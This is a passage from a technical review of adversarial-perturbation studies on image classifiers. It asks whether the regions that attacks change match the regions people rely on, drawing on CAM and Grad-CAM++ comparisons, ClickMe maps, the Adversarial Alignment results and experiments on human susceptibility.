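The CAM results are easier to compare with chance because in 2019 Xu and colleagues set the threshold at the 70% quantile of the map. B therefore covers about 30% of the picture, and chance is at most about 0.55. If the 2018 averages used a similar threshold, C&W's 0.65 and StrAttack's 0.77 are both above chance. Squaring these scores gives the share of the squared change inside B, about 42% for C&W and 59% for StrAttack. The changes would then be clearly concentrated in B, though around two fifths of StrAttack's squared change would still lie outside it.

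### Precision against Grad-CAM++

*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* uses a different score. For each photograph, the researchers marked the pixels where SSIM, the measure of structural similarity, showed distortion above a threshold. They also marked the pixels where Grad-CAM++ exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of the distorted pixels that fall in the Grad-CAM++ region. They adjusted the attacks so that each fooled the network on nearly every image in the ImageNet validation set. FPGAP is the faster version of their attack:

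| Attack | Pixels distorted | Precision | Share of the Grad-CAM++ region distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient method) | 98.2% | 0.161 | 97.6% |
| FGM, its l2 version | 66.8% | 0.198 | 77.5% |
| PGD, l-infinity | 32.2% | 0.133 | 25.0% |
| PGD, l2 | 30.2% | 0.167 | 25.9% |
| FPGAP | 4.5% | 0.358 | 8.4% |

*Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* doesn't give a chance level, but we can estimate one from its row for FGSM. FGSM distorted almost every pixel, so its precision must be close to the share of the picture inside the Grad-CAM++ region. This puts chance at about 16%. FPGAP's precision is a little over twice that, while both versions of PGD were close to chance or below it.

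The difference is real but smaller than the paper's example pictures suggest. Over the whole dataset, an average of 64% of the pixels that FPGAP distorted lay outside the region. The paper also reports a low overlap with the area outside the region, but FPGAP distorts so few pixels that this overlap would be low wherever those pixels were.

SSIM may also have made the ordinary attacks look worse, because it treats the same change as a greater distortion in a smooth area. Suppose an attack adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5. In a patch of sky whose pixel values also have a standard deviation of 5, the structural part of SSIM falls by about 0.33, ignoring the formula's stabilising constants. In a patch of fur with a standard deviation of 40, it falls by only 0.008. An attack that changed the sky and an animal equally would therefore appear to have distorted mainly the background.

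### Comparing the network with itself

The mask B and the perturbation both come from the network under attack. They are especially closely related when B comes from the adversarial saliency map, which its designers built to choose pixels for an attack. The map records the slopes that most attacks follow, so a high IS mainly confirms that the attack's location was predictable from the initial slopes.

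The network could recognise objects by quite different features from the ones people use. If it recognised minivans by a dealer's watermark, its slopes would be steep at the watermark, and its CAM for "minivan" would probably be bright there too. An attack that altered the watermark would then get a high IS.

We can still learn something about the network from the score, particularly for CAMs, because agreement isn't guaranteed. An attack could change the label by adding evidence for the wrong class in the background, far from the region that supported the correct class. If it mostly changes that supporting region instead, we have learned where this network's answer is easy to change. PGD's near-chance precision also shows that such a comparison can find little agreement.

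Measuring how well a heatmap agrees with a CAM can't replace comparing it with human perception, even if CAMs agree fairly well with human perception. Suppose a heatmap has a correlation of 0.6 with the CAM, and the CAM has a correlation of 0.6 with a map collected from people. The correlation between the heatmap and the human map could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

A picture of 100 equal cells shows how far apart the two can be. People rely on 20 of the cells to recognise the object. The mask B covers 10 other cells, and the perturbation is distributed like this:

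| Region | Cells | Share of squared change | Compared with an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask B | 10 | 81% | 8.1 times |
| Cells people rely on | 20 | 4% | 0.2 times |
| Everything else | 70 | 15% | 0.21 times |

The IS is √0.81, or 0.9, which is close to the maximum and far above the chance level of 0.32. But the cells people rely on receive only a fifth of the perturbation they would get if it were spread evenly.

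### Discriminative regions for two classes

Xu and colleagues (2019) go beyond a single score by comparing perturbations with the regions for both the true class and the target. In one example, they made a network label a Japanese spaniel "bullfrog". The patches that mainly suppressed the true class lay on the dog's face, which the CAM also marked for "Japanese spaniel". The patches that mainly promoted the target matched the CAM for "bullfrog". When they attacked several photographs of bald eagles with "hen" as the target, patches that both suppressed the true class and promoted the target appeared on the region important for the eagle. They explain that such patches are useful where the regions for the two classes overlap.

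The match with the target's region is weaker evidence than the match with the true class's region, because the target's region comes from a CAM computed on the photograph after the attack. If the perturbation produced a response to "bullfrog" anywhere in the picture, the map would tend to be bright there. The CAM for the true class comes from the unaltered photograph, so the perturbation can't have influenced it.

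When they also attacked the spaniel with "acoustic guitar" and "desktop computer" as targets, the promoting patches moved, much as SAIF's changes moved between an animal's face and body. A fair test should therefore attack each photograph with many targets and report results for suppressing and promoting patches separately.

Another experiment in the paper does involve human judgement, but it examines the network's units instead of the pixels the attack changed. It uses Broden, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the pixels belonging to particular colours, materials, textures, parts, objects and scenes. For each unit, the researchers took the areas where its response was in the top 5%. They divided the overlap between these areas and a concept's marked pixels by the total area the two covered, and averaged the result over all concepts. They then ran an untargeted attack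 and measured how much each unit's areas changed.

The units that changed most matched the human labels better than randomly chosen units did. The difference was statistically significant in most comparisons and tended to be stronger in later layers. For instance, when an attack caused an airliner to be classified as a "seashore", an airplane unit responded less and a beach unit responded more. A unit for blue hardly changed, which makes sense because both sky and sea are blue.

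To test whether such units contribute to the attack's success, they switched off ten of the sensitive units that matched human concepts. On 1,000 test images, accuracy under a short attack rose from 41.7% to 60.1%, compared with 40.5% when they switched off ten random units. This is better evidence than the correlation alone that attacks work partly through units that match human concepts. It doesn't show that the perturbation lies on the parts of an object people rely on, because a unit that responds to airplanes can be responding to a texture people don't notice.

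### Collecting importance from people

A test of location alignment could start with photographs in which people have outlined the parts of the object, as they have for some photographs in Broden. Researchers can then check whether a heatmap highlights a minivan's wheels more strongly than its doors. The outlines don't show how much each region helps people recognise the object, so researchers also have to record this in a human importance map. They can collect such a map using several methods, which measure different things.

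Participants can click on the regions they consider most informative, as in the online game ClickMe. This is cheap and produces detailed maps, but it measures what people believe helps them recognize an object. They may click on a van's wheel because it is easy to name, and overlook its outline because it is hard to click on.

Partial viewing directly measures how much each part of an image contributes to recognition. Researchers reveal a few random patches of each photograph and ask participants what it shows. If participants are right 70% of the time when the front wheel is visible and 50% of the time when it isn't, seeing the wheel raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. This method requires many trials, and cutting the picture into patches disrupts features that span several of them. The result also depends on which answers participants can choose from. A wheel is enough to tell a minivan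 from a badger but helps little in telling a minivan from an estate car, so participants should choose among the same classes as the network.

Eye tracking records where people look, which may not be what they use to recognise an object. People can recognise many objects at a glance, using parts of the picture they never look at directly. Their eyes may also go to a bright headlight that has little to do with their answer. Partial viewing is the best of these measures for location alignment, and the result would be stronger if clicks or gaze led to the same conclusion.

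Whatever the method, participants shouldn't see the heatmaps beforehand, and researchers should decide which regions are important before computing any perturbations. Otherwise it is too easy to find a nameable part of the object under every bright spot.

### Scores and their ceiling

Enrichment is a simple way to compare the two maps. It is a region's share of the squared change divided by its share of the picture, so the human region in the 100-cell example has an enrichment of 0.2. An evenly spread change would give a value of 1. The drawback is that researchers have to decide where the important region ends.

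Rank correlation avoids this decision. It compares how the cells rank by brightness in the heatmap with how they rank by importance to people. However, it can give a group-sparse attack an unfairly low score. Suppose five of 100 cells are equally bright, the rest are dark, and the bright cells are the five that people find most important. The rank correlation is only about 0.38, because the heatmap doesn't rank the other 95 cells. Both measures are therefore worth reporting, along with the highest value that a perturbation with the same number of changed cells could reach.

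People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any heatmap can match their average. To estimate this limit, one can split the participants at random into two halves, make a map from each half and correlate the two maps. If the correlation is r, the reliability of the map from all the participants is about 2r/(1 + r), and the square root of that reliability is the highest correlation to expect from a perfect predictor. With r = 0.5, the reliability is 0.67 and the limit is about 0.82, so a heatmap with a correlation of 0.4 would reach about half the limit.

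It also helps to calculate how well a single participant's map correlates with the average of the other participants' maps. If that correlation is only 0.4, a heatmap that scores 0.4 agrees with the group as well as a typical person does.

### Baselines

A heatmap can match a human importance map for reasons unrelated to how the network recognises objects. To check for this, researchers can run simple alternatives through the same test:

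- **An object mask**, which is equally bright over the whole object.
- **A central blob**, which is the same for every photograph.
- **An edge map**, which is bright wherever neighbouring pixels differ strongly.
- **Shuffled heatmaps**, taken from other photographs or moved to a different position in the same one.

The object mask matters most for claims about parts. Suppose a minivan covers 40% of a photograph and its wheels cover 5%, while 60% of the perturbation's squared change falls on the van and 7.5% on the wheels. The wheels have an enrichment of 1.5, but so does the van as a whole. The wheels make up an eighth of the van and receive an eighth of the change on it, so the perturbation is no more concentrated on the wheels than on the rest of the van.

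A central blob can score well if the objects are centred in the images, and an edge map can score well if the object parts have strong outlines. If a heatmap does no better than an edge map, we have little reason to think that its agreement with people depends on what the network has learned.

Shuffling a heatmap should preserve its clusters. If researchers scatter the individual cells instead, the random heatmaps will all be fairly even and have similar scores, so a real heatmap with a few large clusters can seem significantly better than chance through luck. Researchers can also use heatmaps from other photographs for comparison, which keeps both the clusters and any general tendency to be bright in the centre.

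### Randomising the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed a check that applies equally well to perturbation heatmaps. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and recomputed its saliency maps. With some widely used methods, the maps hardly changed, so they couldn't have depended much on what the network had learned. In another version of the check, they trained the network on randomly shuffled labels.

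For perturbations, researchers would attack the trained network and a randomised copy on the same photographs, with the same attack settings, and compare both heatmaps with the human importance map. The randomised copy won't label the photographs correctly, so the attack should start from whatever label it gives. If its heatmaps match the human map equally well, the agreement must come from the photographs or the attack. A network trained on shuffled labels is also a useful comparison because it has learned to tell the training photographs apart, but not which features the photographs of a class share.

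IS can't replace this check. A randomised network also has slopes for an attack to follow, so its perturbations could get a high IS when B comes from the same network.

### Confining the attack

A heatmap shows where an attack changed the image, but not how much worse the attack would have done elsewhere. Researchers can test this by confining the attack to one part of the object, or excluding it from that part, and measuring how large the perturbation must be to succeed in each case.

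If the network responds roughly linearly, the smallest l2 change within a region is the gap between the two logits divided by the norm of the slopes in that region. Suppose the gap is 6, and the norm of the slopes is 3 on the minivan's wheels and 4 on the rest of the picture. The norm for the whole picture is √(9 + 16) = 5. The attack then needs:

| Where the attack may change pixels | Smallest l2 norm |
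|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1.2 |
| Wheels only | 2.0 |
| Everything except the wheels | 1.5 |

When the attack can change any part of the picture, 36% of the squared change falls on the wheels. If they cover 5% of the picture, their enrichment is about 7, and the heatmap will make the attack look dependent on them. But barring the attack from the wheels raises the necessary change by only a quarter, so they are an efficient place to attack but not an essential one. Because no restriction can make the attack easier, the researchers should repeat these measurements for other regions of the same size and shape, both on the van and in the background.

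Xu and colleagues did two experiments of this kind. In the first, they confined attacks to the patches that contributed most to changing the logits. Across 5,000 images, this reduced the average number of pixel values that StrAttack changed on a ResNet from 30,823 to 18,744, and the average l2 norm from 1.25 to 1.13. The norm can fall because StrAttack doesn't minimise it alone, and the new attack didn't have to find the sparse pattern again. So a tight restriction doesn't necessarily require a larger perturbation. In the second, the flatworm attack, confining the perturbation to the true class's region made the attack harder. But this is a single example, and it again uses the CAM instead of a human importance map. Repeating the experiment with regions collected from people, and with untargeted attacks as well, would be a much better test of location alignment.

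### Predicting what the network will do

Even a heatmap that passes all of these tests may not help anyone understand the network. To test its usefulness, researchers can ask people to predict network behavior they haven't seen. For example, participants could look at a photograph of a minivan and say whether the network would still answer "minivan" if a bush hid the wheels. The researchers would then cover the wheels and run the network to check. Casper and colleagues made a successful prediction of this kind when they pasted a traffic light beside a bee, but they made it themselves rather than asking participants.

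The participants should be people who haven't worked with the network. One group sees only the photographs and the network's answers. A second also sees the perturbation heatmaps, and a third sees heatmaps from other photographs without knowing it. A fourth could see edge maps or ordinary saliency maps. Suppose accuracy is 55% without heatmaps, 65% with the right ones and 64% with the wrong ones. The improvement would then have little to do with what the heatmaps showed about each photograph, and may have come from a coloured overlay making people look more carefully.

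The questions should include photographs on which the network relies on something people wouldn't expect, such as the dealer's watermark. If the questions cover only cases where the network behaves as a person would, participants can do well by imagining their own answers, and a heatmap that matches human perception will seem more useful than it is.

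## Whether the highlighted regions match those people rely on

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023), the most direct test, found at best moderate agreement between the regions highlighted by perturbations and those people rely on. Agreement was lower for more accurate networks. The researchers attacked 283 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs and compared each perturbation with a map of the regions people had marked as important for recognising the object.

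### How people made the maps

The maps come from ClickMe, an online game that ran from February to September 2017. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) describes the game in detail. The player saw a photograph with its category name above it, and painted over the parts that seemed most informative for recognising that category. The cursor left a trail of squares 14 pixels wide. As the player painted, a neural network received only the painted parts, with each square enlarged to 21 pixels wide, and classified the object. The round ended when the correct category was among the network's top five answers or after seven seconds, and players earned more points for faster rounds.

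The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs, or about 2.4 per photograph. Combining a photograph's maps shows how often players painted each pixel. Players nearly always painted the faces of animals, even snakes. They favoured the front of inanimate objects and distinctive parts such as wheels, engines and cockpits.

There is little sign that players learned to paint whatever the network responded to. For the 200 most active players, the network answered correctly in 53.64% of their first rounds and 53.61% of their later ones. On ten photographs, the maps also correlated at 0.59 with maps from Clicktionary, an earlier game in which both players were human.

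Since the players already knew the category, the maps record what they believed would help someone recognise the object. To test these beliefs, the researchers flashed partly hidden pictures at 120 other people, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each picture showed an animal. People who saw the regions favoured by ClickMe players reached their best accuracy with 6% of the pixels visible. A second group saw regions from Salicon, a dataset that records where people move the mouse when they view pictures without a task. This group needed to see the whole picture to reach its best accuracy.

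People can therefore quickly tell animals from other things using only the painted regions. The experiment doesn't show that people need those regions, or that the regions would be enough to tell a badger from a similar animal, as an ImageNet classifier must.

### Attacking 283 networks

Most of the networks came from a public library of trained image classifiers. They included 127 convolutional networks, 123 vision transformers and 15 hybrids of the two. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and processes each one using information from all the others. The researchers seem to have trained the remaining 18 networks themselves, 14 to match ClickMe maps and four on adversarial examples.

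The researchers attacked each of 1,000 photographs using untargeted PGD with an l2 limit, taking three gradient steps at each trial limit. They used binary search to look for the smallest limit at which the attack changed the label. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between each photograph's perturbation and its ClickMe map, and averaged the correlations.

Across the networks, this average tended to fall as ImageNet accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.53. MixNet-L, a convolutional network with 78.98% accuracy, had an alignment of 0.38. EVA, a very large vision transformer and the most accurate network in the study at 89.57%, had an alignment of −0.15. Its perturbations tended to be stronger where people had not clicked, and in the paper's examples they mainly affected the background.

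The figure of −0.53 pools all kinds of network, so the decline may partly reflect a shift from convolutional networks to vision transformers rather than an effect of accuracy itself. Convolutional networks were much better aligned on average, and many of the most accurate networks in the study were transformers.

The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers reduced a perturbation, which has three signed colour values at every pixel, to one number per pixel for comparison with a ClickMe map. If they kept the signs, a strong darkening of a monkey's face would rank below no change at all, and the correlation would understate how well the locations agree.

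### Tolerance and alignment

Linsley and colleagues (2023) distinguish alignment, which depends on where a perturbation changes the image, from perturbation tolerance, which is the average l2 size of the smallest successful perturbation they could find. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a snow monkey. One network mislabels it after a faint perturbation and another only after a much stronger one, but both perturbations align poorly with the ClickMe map. Linsley and colleagues' ideal is a network that an attacker can fool only by making a large change to the monkey's face.

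The size of the perturbation an attack needs and the heatmap's ranking of pixels can vary independently. In the linear example of the minivan's wheels, the gap between the logits was 6 and the norm of the slopes was 5, so the attack needed a perturbation of size 1.2. Halving every slope while keeping the gap the same doubles this size to 2.4 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

Across the 283 networks, tolerance rose with accuracy (rank correlation 0.70) while alignment fell. EVA was about as tolerant as networks trained on adversarial examples, despite its negative alignment. Most networks had either high tolerance or moderate alignment, and few had both. The newer classifiers in this group withstood larger perturbations, but those perturbations usually did not fall on more sensible places.

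The tolerance figures are less reliable than the alignment figures. An attack with three gradient steps is weak and may miss smaller perturbations that would have worked. Input size also affects them, because the researchers prepared the photographs separately for each network. EVA takes pictures 336 pixels wide, whereas many classifiers take 224. Changing every pixel value by the same amount gives an l2 norm 1.5 times as large in the bigger picture, and the paper doesn't mention a correction for this.

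A smaller check used the C&W attack on 100 of the networks and 100 photographs. Across networks, tolerance to C&W correlated at 0.71 with tolerance to PGD, and the alignment scores from the two attacks correlated at 0.87. The choice between these two attacks therefore has little effect on which networks score as better aligned.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, also found only a loose link between resistance to attack and similarity to people, using different measures of both. They attacked 118 networks with AutoAttack, a stronger test that combines four attacks, and compared the results with the networks' scores on 106 benchmarks. Average similarity to brain recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack, and average similarity to human behaviour explained 7.1% under the weakest attack. These results support the distinction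 between resistance to attack and similarity to people, but they don't test whether perturbations fall on the regions people rely on, because the benchmarks don't measure location.

### How good is a correlation of 0.38?

Other ClickMe studies report how well people agree with each other, though *Adversarial Alignment* doesn't. In the original study, two random players' blurred maps of the same photograph correlated at 0.58 on average. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) split the players into random halves, and the average maps of the two halves correlated at 0.66.

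MixNet-L's 0.38 is 58% of this last figure. But by the reliability formula, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.89, and 0.38 is 43% of that. Both percentages are rough and may be too low, because blurring tends to raise such correlations and the paper doesn't mention blurring the perturbations.

Some of the agreement can arise without any knowledge of the object. Maps that two players made of different photographs correlated at 0.18, probably because objects tend to be near the centre. As a baseline, Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps, which is a blob in the centre of the image. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested had saliency maps that matched human maps better than this baseline did. *Adversarial Alignment* reports no such baseline for perturbations.

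A rank correlation over the whole picture also rewards a heatmap for covering the object, whichever parts it favours. Suppose an animal fills 40 of 100 cells. People consider the 10 cells of its face very important, the 30 cells of its body somewhat important and the background irrelevant. Three simple heatmaps would score as follows:

| Where the heatmap is bright | Rank correlation with the human map |
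|---|---|
| The whole animal, evenly | 0.98 |
| The body but not the face | 0.65 |
| The face only | 0.60 |

The heatmap that misses the face scores higher than the one that marks exactly the part people consider most important. So we can't tell from a score of 0.38 whether MixNet-L's perturbations single out the parts people use or just fall loosely on the object. The pictures in the paper suggest the latter. According to Linsley and colleagues (2023), attacks on all networks except those trained on human maps affected the surroundings at least as much as the object.

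### Training networks to match the maps

Fel and colleagues tried to change which regions a network relies on. Their method, the neural harmonizer, adds a penalty to ordinary training when the network's saliency map differs from the ClickMe map. For each training photograph that has a ClickMe map, it works like this:

1. The computer calculates the input gradient, which gives the network's saliency map.
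2. It makes a series of smaller, blurrier copies of the saliency map and of the human map.
3. It rescales each copy to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then sets all negative values to 0, so that only the areas of above-average importance count.
4. It measures the l2 distance between the two maps at every size and adds up the distances.
5. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce this sum together with the usual classification error.

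With g for the saliency map and φ for the human map, the whole loss is:

λ₁ Σ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖₂ + classification loss + λ₂ Σ θ²

Pᵢ makes the copy at size i, z rescales it, and the plus sign sets negative values to 0. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

The method uses smaller copies of the maps because people don't click with pixel precision. Suppose the human map of four neighbouring cells is (0, 0, 0, 4) and the saliency map is (0, 0, 4, 0). The two differ at full size. If the computer averages the cells in pairs (a simpler step than the blurring in the real method), both become (0, 2) and there is no penalty at that size. A saliency map of (4, 0, 0, 0) would become (2, 0) and still be penalised. The method therefore penalises a near miss less than a distant one.

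Without this training, the best of the 84 networks reached only 38% of the agreement between the two halves of the players. That agreement was a correlation of 0.66, so the 38% corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.25 and isn't comparable with MixNet-L's 0.38. Training with the harmonizer raised a vision transformer's score from 28.7% to 72.6% and its ImageNet accuracy by about four percentage points.

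A network could learn to be sensitive to the regions people rely on without using the information in them as people do. Fel and colleagues therefore asked 199 people to recognise animals in pictures that revealed between 1% and 100% of the important pixels, and gave the same pictures to the networks. They compared how quickly accuracy rose as more pixels were revealed. Harmonized networks, especially the vision transformer, were more like people on this test too, although they hadn't trained on it.

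Ordinary networks that agreed with people about where the important features are did not reliably agree with them about how to use those features. A network's match with ClickMe maps correlated at 0.51 with its match to people's accuracy curves. With maps from Clicktionary, which Fel and colleagues consider more reliable, the correlation was 0.21 and not statistically significant. A heatmap that highlights the right part of an object is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that part as a person would.

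*Adversarial Alignment* then attacked 14 harmonized networks of several designs. The perturbations for these networks matched the ClickMe maps significantly better than those for any other network. In the monkey example, the attack distorted only the face. A harmonized ResNet50 had a tolerance of 14.69, compared with 23.95 for one trained on adversarial examples, and was 14% more accurate. Both tolerances exceed 10, the paper's stated maximum perturbation, so the units are unclear. The paper also lists a "human alignment" of 72.6% for the harmonized vision transformer, but this is the same as Fel and colleagues' figure for saliency maps, so it probably doesn't describe the perturbations.

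As expected, these perturbations moved to the regions people had clicked on, because the training shapes the input gradient to match ClickMe maps and an l2 attack follows that gradient. The test photographs came from a separate part of ImageNet, so the networks can't simply have memorised the maps for those photographs, but the maps came from the same game as the training maps. The result shows that researchers can train a network so that its perturbations fall on the regions people rely on, but it gives no reason to expect this in a network without such training.

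Gaze can serve the same purpose as clicks. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) used maps of where bird experts looked in photographs of birds. During adversarial training, these maps set how much each part of the picture counted toward the size of a perturbation. Before this training, the saliency maps covered the bird's whole body, but the experts had looked mostly at one part, such as the head. The saliency maps overlapped more with the experts' gaze as the researchers made the training stronger, but accuracy fell somewhat. These measurements again concern saliency maps, so it is still an open question whether attacks on these networks also concentrate on the head.

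### What newer studies add

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the comparison between perturbations and human maps on newer networks. Recent work on human importance compares human maps with heatmaps other than perturbations.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, compared the smoothed gradients of several hundred classifiers with ClickMe maps. Agreement was highest for an adversarially trained ResNet50, which captured about half of the variance in the human maps, and dropped steeply in more accurate networks. The researchers attribute the drop to the networks' use of background textures, overall image statistics and even labels in the picture. This supports the earlier finding that alignment gets worse among the most accurate classifiers, although agreement improved with accuracy before it dropped. The most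 accurate networks in the comparison belonged to the EVA family, whose EVA-02 dates from 2023, so the result may not hold for later designs.

The training objective can also change alignment while the design and data stay the same. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 versions of a network with different mixtures of two goals, classifying images and modeling what images look like. Saliency maps agreed best with ClickMe maps when training combined both goals. Alignment therefore need not keep falling as networks improve. But Thomas Serre of Brown University co-wrote all five of these ClickMe studies, including the original, and the pattern would be much more convincing if an independent group confirmed it with its own human maps.

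For vision-language models, which connect images with text, the closest evidence concerns gaze. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the attention weights of four such models with the eye movements of 49 people describing 200 images. Attention weights record how strongly a model draws on each part of the image as it produces a description. The models differed only in the networks that process the image and generate the text. Models that generated text with an LSTM, an older design that produces one word after another from a running memory, reached 81–89% of the best score that human agreement allows. Models that used a transformer instead reached 47–74%.

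The LSTM maps were also more diffuse and changed little between the two description tasks, so a high score can come from a blurry map that covers everything people might look at. Attention weights are a poor substitute for a perturbation heatmap. When Fel and colleagues compared their vision transformers' attention maps with ClickMe maps, the correlation was 0.393 for the ordinary version and 0.38 for the harmonized one, even though the harmonizer had greatly changed the gradient, which determines where an attack falls.

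### The missing test of group-sparse heatmaps

*Adversarial Alignment* used only dense attacks, which can change every pixel. The researchers chose attacks that give continuous values because these are easy to rank against a ClickMe map. But the heatmaps that prompted claims about lacewing wings and minivan wheels come from group-sparse attacks, which leave most patches unchanged.

The results could easily differ, because a rank correlation ignores how much brighter one patch is than another, whereas a group-sparse attack tends to keep only the most effective patches. In the earlier 100-cell picture, for example, five patches on the animal's face might be by far the brightest, while among the other 95 the background is slightly brighter than the animal. The rank correlation with the human map would then be about −0.5, although most of the squared change may be on the face. A group-sparse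 attack on the same network might change just those five patches. EVA's score of −0.15 and MixNet-L's 0.38 therefore don't settle whether group-sparse perturbations of those networks would fall on the object.

No published study appears to have compared group-sparse heatmaps with human importance maps. Xu et al. and Sadiku et al. instead used maps from the network under attack, and Heshmati et al. describe the regions their attack highlights as critical to the network.

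*Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) compares group-sparse perturbations with class activation maps by eye and finds that most of the perturbations cover the most discriminative areas of the objects. But in a photograph of a killer whale with its trainer, the perturbation fell on the trainer. The class activation map also highlighted the trainer, and the paper suggests that the network had learned to associate trainers with killer whales. The perturbation therefore matched the network's map, but someone asked to mark the parts that identify a killer whale would presumably have marked the whale.

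## Whether people can read the perturbations or are influenced by them

Human importance maps show which parts of a photograph people rely on, but not how people respond when an attack alters the photograph. Researchers study this by showing people adversarial images and asking them to choose a label. Some researchers report that people usually agree with the network, and others that people hardly agree with it at all. Much of this difference arises because their tasks measure different abilities.

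Suppose an attack makes a network label a photograph of a minivan "badger". Someone looking at the altered photograph might show any of these:

- **Influence.** The perturbation makes the person slightly more likely to find the picture badger-like, whether or not they notice it.
- **Guessing.** The person sees a minivan. Told that a machine gave a strange answer, and offered "badger" and "teapot", they pick "badger".
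- **Understanding.** The person knows what made the network answer "badger", well enough to predict its answer to another picture.

A faint pattern may influence someone who couldn't describe it. Someone else may guess "badger" from a grey stripe without knowing whether the network responded to that stripe. A developer may fully understand the network's mistake and still see only a minivan in the image.

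### Pictures shown for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations designed to influence people did so. Nobody can measure the gradient of a human brain, so they attacked ten convolutional networks together and relied on the perturbations transferring to people. For the main test, they kept only the perturbations that fooled all ten networks.

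They also put a "retinal" layer in front of each network, which blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. Human vision is sharp only near the point where someone is looking. At each position in the picture, the layer removes detail finer than min(αθ, β). Here θ is the angle between that position and the centre, as seen from the participant's chair, α sets how quickly the blur increases with that angle, and β is the blur's upper limit. The blur follows measurements of the macaque visual system. In the experiment, the corners were about 10 degrees from the centre. The attack computes its gradient through this layer, so fine detail in the corners that a person couldn't see doesn't make the attack more effective.

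The 38 participants sorted ImageNet photographs into two classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each photograph appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed one of two buttons, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. With so little time, people made mistakes even on unaltered photographs, so a weak influence from the perturbations could show up as a few more mistakes. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255, which people could see on the screen. This is four times the limit in the experiments that attacked 64 networks together.

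Noise of this strength might cause mistakes just by spoiling the picture, so Elsayed and colleagues used two controls. In the first, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. This keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its match with the picture. In the second, neither answer was correct. Participants might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards either "cat" or "dog" by up to 40 levels, and have to choose between those two answers. If the perturbation only spoiled the picture, they would choose the targeted class half of the time.

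They chose it significantly more than half of the time in all three groups of images. This is the better evidence of influence, because spoiling a picture of an aeroplane should not by itself make it look more like a dog when the attack aimed at "dog".

The paper shows the size of the effects only in a graph, but *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for the first control. People made 4 to 9 percentage points more errors with the perturbation than with the upside-down version (95% confidence interval). Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66. The effect on networks was far larger. For cats and dogs, a ResNet that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to make the perturbations was 93% accurate with the upside-down version and 8.7% accurate with the real one.

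Some of the human errors may have occurred because the perturbation hid part of the animal, such as a cat's face, while the same perturbation upside down hid something else. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this possibility by letting 50 other people view the cats and dogs without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% in the control condition. The perturbation therefore slightly impaired recognition even with unlimited viewing time, and hiding part of the animal could explain some of the original effect, though it can't easily explain the aeroplane result.

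We also don't know which changes influenced people. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the attacks broke up some edges, strengthened others, altered textures and exploited dark areas, but they ran no controlled test of these patterns. In their most striking example, four people chose "snake" for a picture of a spider, but only six people viewed it.

### Two versions of one picture, without a time limit

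Veerabadran and colleagues then tested whether much smaller perturbations, with at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels of change, influence people. People shown one such picture with no time limit made few errors in naming the object, even at 16 levels. So the researchers showed two versions of the same photograph side by side, again with no time limit, and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the answer. Guessing would again give 50%.

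| The two versions | Participants | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less cat-like | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

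(Cats and trucks stand in for several classes here. Each participant saw 96 pairs, plus eight easy ones that checked whether they were paying attention.)

Each comparison has a weakness that another addresses. In the first, the attack might simply sharpen one cat and blur the other. In the second, the mirrored perturbation has the same statistics, but the unmirrored one distorts the picture more visibly, and people might choose the more distorted picture. The researchers found that perceived distortion didn't explain the choices. The third comparison best rules out such preferences. Participants saw, say, two versions of an omelette and were sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Anyone who always preferred the sharper or the more distorted omelette would give the same answer to both questions and score 50%. But these questions are odd,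 and people may have interpreted them in different ways.

The bias grew with the size of the perturbation but was already present at 2 levels, where it's hard to believe that anyone could see a cat. At that size, people in the third comparison chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in making the perturbations. The effect is real, but measuring it took hundreds of participants. Cohen's d was 0.18, about the same as in the other two comparisons. If participants' scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means that about 57% of them scored above 50%, compared with half if everyone were guessing.

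The human bias is also hard to predict for a particular picture. Across pictures, it correlated with the bias of an unseen network at only 0.13 to 0.29, depending on the comparison.

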